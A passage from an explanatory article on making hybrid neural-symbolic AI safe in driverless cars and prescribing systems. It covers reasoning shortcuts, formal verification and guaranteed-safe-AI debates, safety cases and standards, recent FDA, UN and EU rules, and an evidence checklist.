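The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in the training images, but this is expensive. Even then, a flexible network may fit the labelled combinations of concepts but get others wrong. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about 2.1 million possible combinations.

Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. In the 2023 experiments, hybrids trained only to add pairs of handwritten digits misread almost every digit, though one of the three kinds still got nearly all the sums right. When trained to predict the product as well, they recognised more than 98% of the digits, by the researchers' measure. A driving network might learn to predict where the car stops as well as whether it stops, since drivers stop at a line for a red light but almost anywhere for a pedestrian.

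Engineers can also look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents a program that searches a set of rules for shortcuts and adds rules to remove them. In the driving example, an engineer could add a rule that a red and a green light cannot be on together. The network could then no longer report a red light for a pedestrian who appears beside a green light. But this works only if the training data includes such scenes, and some rules, like those of addition, cannot be changed.

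*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) ties each concept to a few labelled examples, which takes less work than labelling everything. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) makes the shortcuts visible without removing them. It trains several networks to predict different concepts wherever the rules allow. If some predict a pedestrian and others a red light, the system can treat both concepts as uncertain.

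Marconato and colleagues compared the published results and found that none of the four remedies tested on the real driving images prevented every shortcut. They conclude that no single remedy suits every application.

Most of this research concerns networks that learn concepts only from final decisions. A detector trained on labelled pedestrians and traffic lights is much less likely to swap them, and companies such as Mobileye train detectors on labelled objects. The risk of such swaps is probably greater in medicine, where hospitals have many records of what doctors decided but few labels for their reasons. Suppose a model learns from past orders to withhold a drug if the patient has an allergy or kidney failure, but swaps the two conditions. If the hospital later allows the drug for patients with kidney failure, the model could allow it for patients with an allergy.

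### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want safety proofs to cover more of the world in which a system operates. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

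The RSS following distance has the same parts on a small scale. Its world model assumes a limit on how hard the car in front can brake, its specification forbids hitting that car, and its verifier is the mathematical proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, even if it is not a complete model of the world. Where possible, they also want it to include more outcomes than can really occur, as a precaution. That would reduce the chance that real events violate the model's assumptions, but someone would still have to measure that chance.

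Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such guarantees will protect anyone from major AI threats soon. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, but there is no complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its onboard software, but this did not guarantee that the rover would land safely or that its computer would not short-circuit.

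Much of the dispute is about how ambitious the specification should be. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body, perhaps for years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Defenders answer that the proposals include narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Such a synthesiser would work more like an allergy checker, which compares a drug order with a list and does not need to predict the drug's effects.

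Another objection comes from the theory of computation. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But engineers already solve many NP-hard verification problems for small networks, so the objection counts more against promising a guarantee for every possible system than against proving something about a system that engineers have kept simple.

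An advocate, apparently the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argued similarly in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems to be verifiable. The advocate also expected AI to match people with PhDs at proving theorems by 2026, and thought this would lead to many safety applications. The theorem-proving forecast was right, and AI-written proofs now cover security properties of more than a hundred software libraries. But those proofs concern code, whose behaviour engineers can describe completely, and better theorem proving improves the verifier much more than the world model.

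Progress on world models is slower. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that an AI system could learn to predict its surroundings while also building a simpler symbolic model that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure how far a simpler model departed from the original, but the combined system is still a proposal. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews research on the safety of learned world models and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough. Errors in observation, memory, planning or control can still lead to unsafe decisions. A model could also predict almost every pedestrian's path correctly but mispredict the few who suddenly run.

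Nobody seems to have produced a guarantee of this kind for a whole car on public roads or for an AI system that treats patients. The approach is more promising for machines such as insulin pumps, which have few possible actions and involve quantities that engineers can measure. Even for a pump, the world model would have to allow for a blocked tube or an unplanned meal.

### Safety cases for driverless cars

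No single proof or test covers every term of the bound, so developers combine several in a safety case. The main claim might be that a robotaxi is acceptably safe in Austin in dry weather. Engineers divide it into smaller claims, such as "the car detects pedestrians in time" and "remote workers answer correctly", and support each one with evidence. They also list their assumptions so that a reviewer can look for false ones.

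Three technical standards guide this work for cars:

- UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address and requires independent assessment. It does not set a minimum score on a road test.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a camera works as designed but cannot see through fog. Engineers try to find unknown dangerous situations and reduce the risk from known ones.
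- ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI components, including their training data, testing and monitoring after release.

Governments have adopted the same approach. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. UN News (2026) reports that these procedures must be audited and cover the driving system's whole life, and that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria.

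A parallel set of global rules requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that these rules set no single performance threshold. The lack of a single threshold makes sense for systems as different as Waymo's and Tesla's, but it leaves much to the judgement of the reviewers of each safety case.

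The January 2026 draft of the UN regulation required a driverless system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports. It is hard to measure whether a system meets this standard. The older UN formula that Olleja and colleagues tested was meant to represent such a driver, but it generally braked later than real drivers had.

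Waymo has published the twelve criteria it uses to decide whether a release is ready. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the company applies them before it changes safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. They cover whether the software meets its requirements, how well it performs where it will operate, how Waymo reduces known risks and how it will detect new ones. Waymo sets targets for the remaining risk in advance and later compares its predictions with crash data.

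Publishing the criteria lets outsiders criticise them, and setting targets in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result. But Waymo's own committees decide whether a release meets the criteria. The company's school-bus defect came from a software update, and such a review is supposed to catch defects of that kind. An independent assessor with access to the test results would make the safety case more convincing.

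### Rules for medical AI

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, so its makers do not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. It must also let clinicians "independently review the basis" for a recommendation so that they do not rely mainly on the software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

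This safeguard works only if the stated basis is the real one and the clinician has time to check it. A system with a reasoning shortcut could give a clear but false reason. A language model could also cite a real guideline but leave out the part of the patient's record that makes the guideline unsuitable.

The FDA revised its guidance on these exemptions in January 2026. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI. Software for patients can still count as a device, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Hospitals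 that use exempt software will have to collect more of the safety evidence themselves.

If an AI system counts as a device, its maker can submit a plan to the FDA that describes future changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they could create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again each time. For an insulin pump, such a plan might let the company retrain the neural network but not raise the cap on the dose. The company would still have to test the new network with the cap, because a cap does not prevent underdosing.

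The European Union has postponed the AI Act's requirements for risk management, documentation and human oversight of high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* explains that medical devices are in the second group. The Act mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle laws.

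One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Companies that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply with the Act. Until the rest are published, makers of medical AI have to work out for themselves how much evidence will be enough.

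None of these standards or rules requires a hybrid design, so a purely learned system can qualify if its maker has good enough evidence. A hybrid can still fail because of poor perception or a badly chosen rule. A hybrid may make some of the evidence easier to produce, since an auditor can read an explicit rule and a computer can verify the code. But the maker also has to show that the rule's inputs are correct and that the rule does not cause harm by blocking good decisions.

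### A checklist for a hybrid system

The evidence for a hybrid should cover each term of the bound, the specification and what happens after release.

| What must be true | Evidence for a car | Evidence for a prescribing system |
|---|---|---|
| The specification expresses what people want | Lawyers and safety engineers judge its decisions in varied scenes, including exceptions | Doctors and pharmacists judge its decisions, including for patients with several illnesses |
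| The rule and its code meet the specification | A machine-checked proof of the monitor's code | A proof, or a test of every combination of drug and allergy |
| Perception keeps its contract | Measured errors for each kind of object, light and weather | Comparison with pharmacists' own reading of full records |
| Concepts mean what their names suggest | Labelled scenes with a pedestrian but no red light, and the reverse | Labelled cases with an allergy but no kidney failure, and the reverse |
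| The world fits the model | Braking tests on wet and icy roads, and records of how often other drivers exceed the assumed limits | Counts of missing allergies and false labels, and regular updates to the drug table |
| The checker does not share the system's failures | Tests with each sensor blocked, and counts of objects that both miss | Counts of the model's own errors that the checker misses |
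| The fallback is safe | Tests of stopping on fast roads, and when another driver is close behind | A clinician available to treat the patient promptly after a blocked order |
| The checker does more good than harm | Paired simulations with and without it, weighted by severity, then road data | A trial with and without it that counts patient outcomes, including delays in treatment |
| The system stays safe after release | New tests after each update, public incident reports and a set threshold for withdrawal | New tests after each change of model or rules, follow-up of patients and a set threshold for withdrawal |
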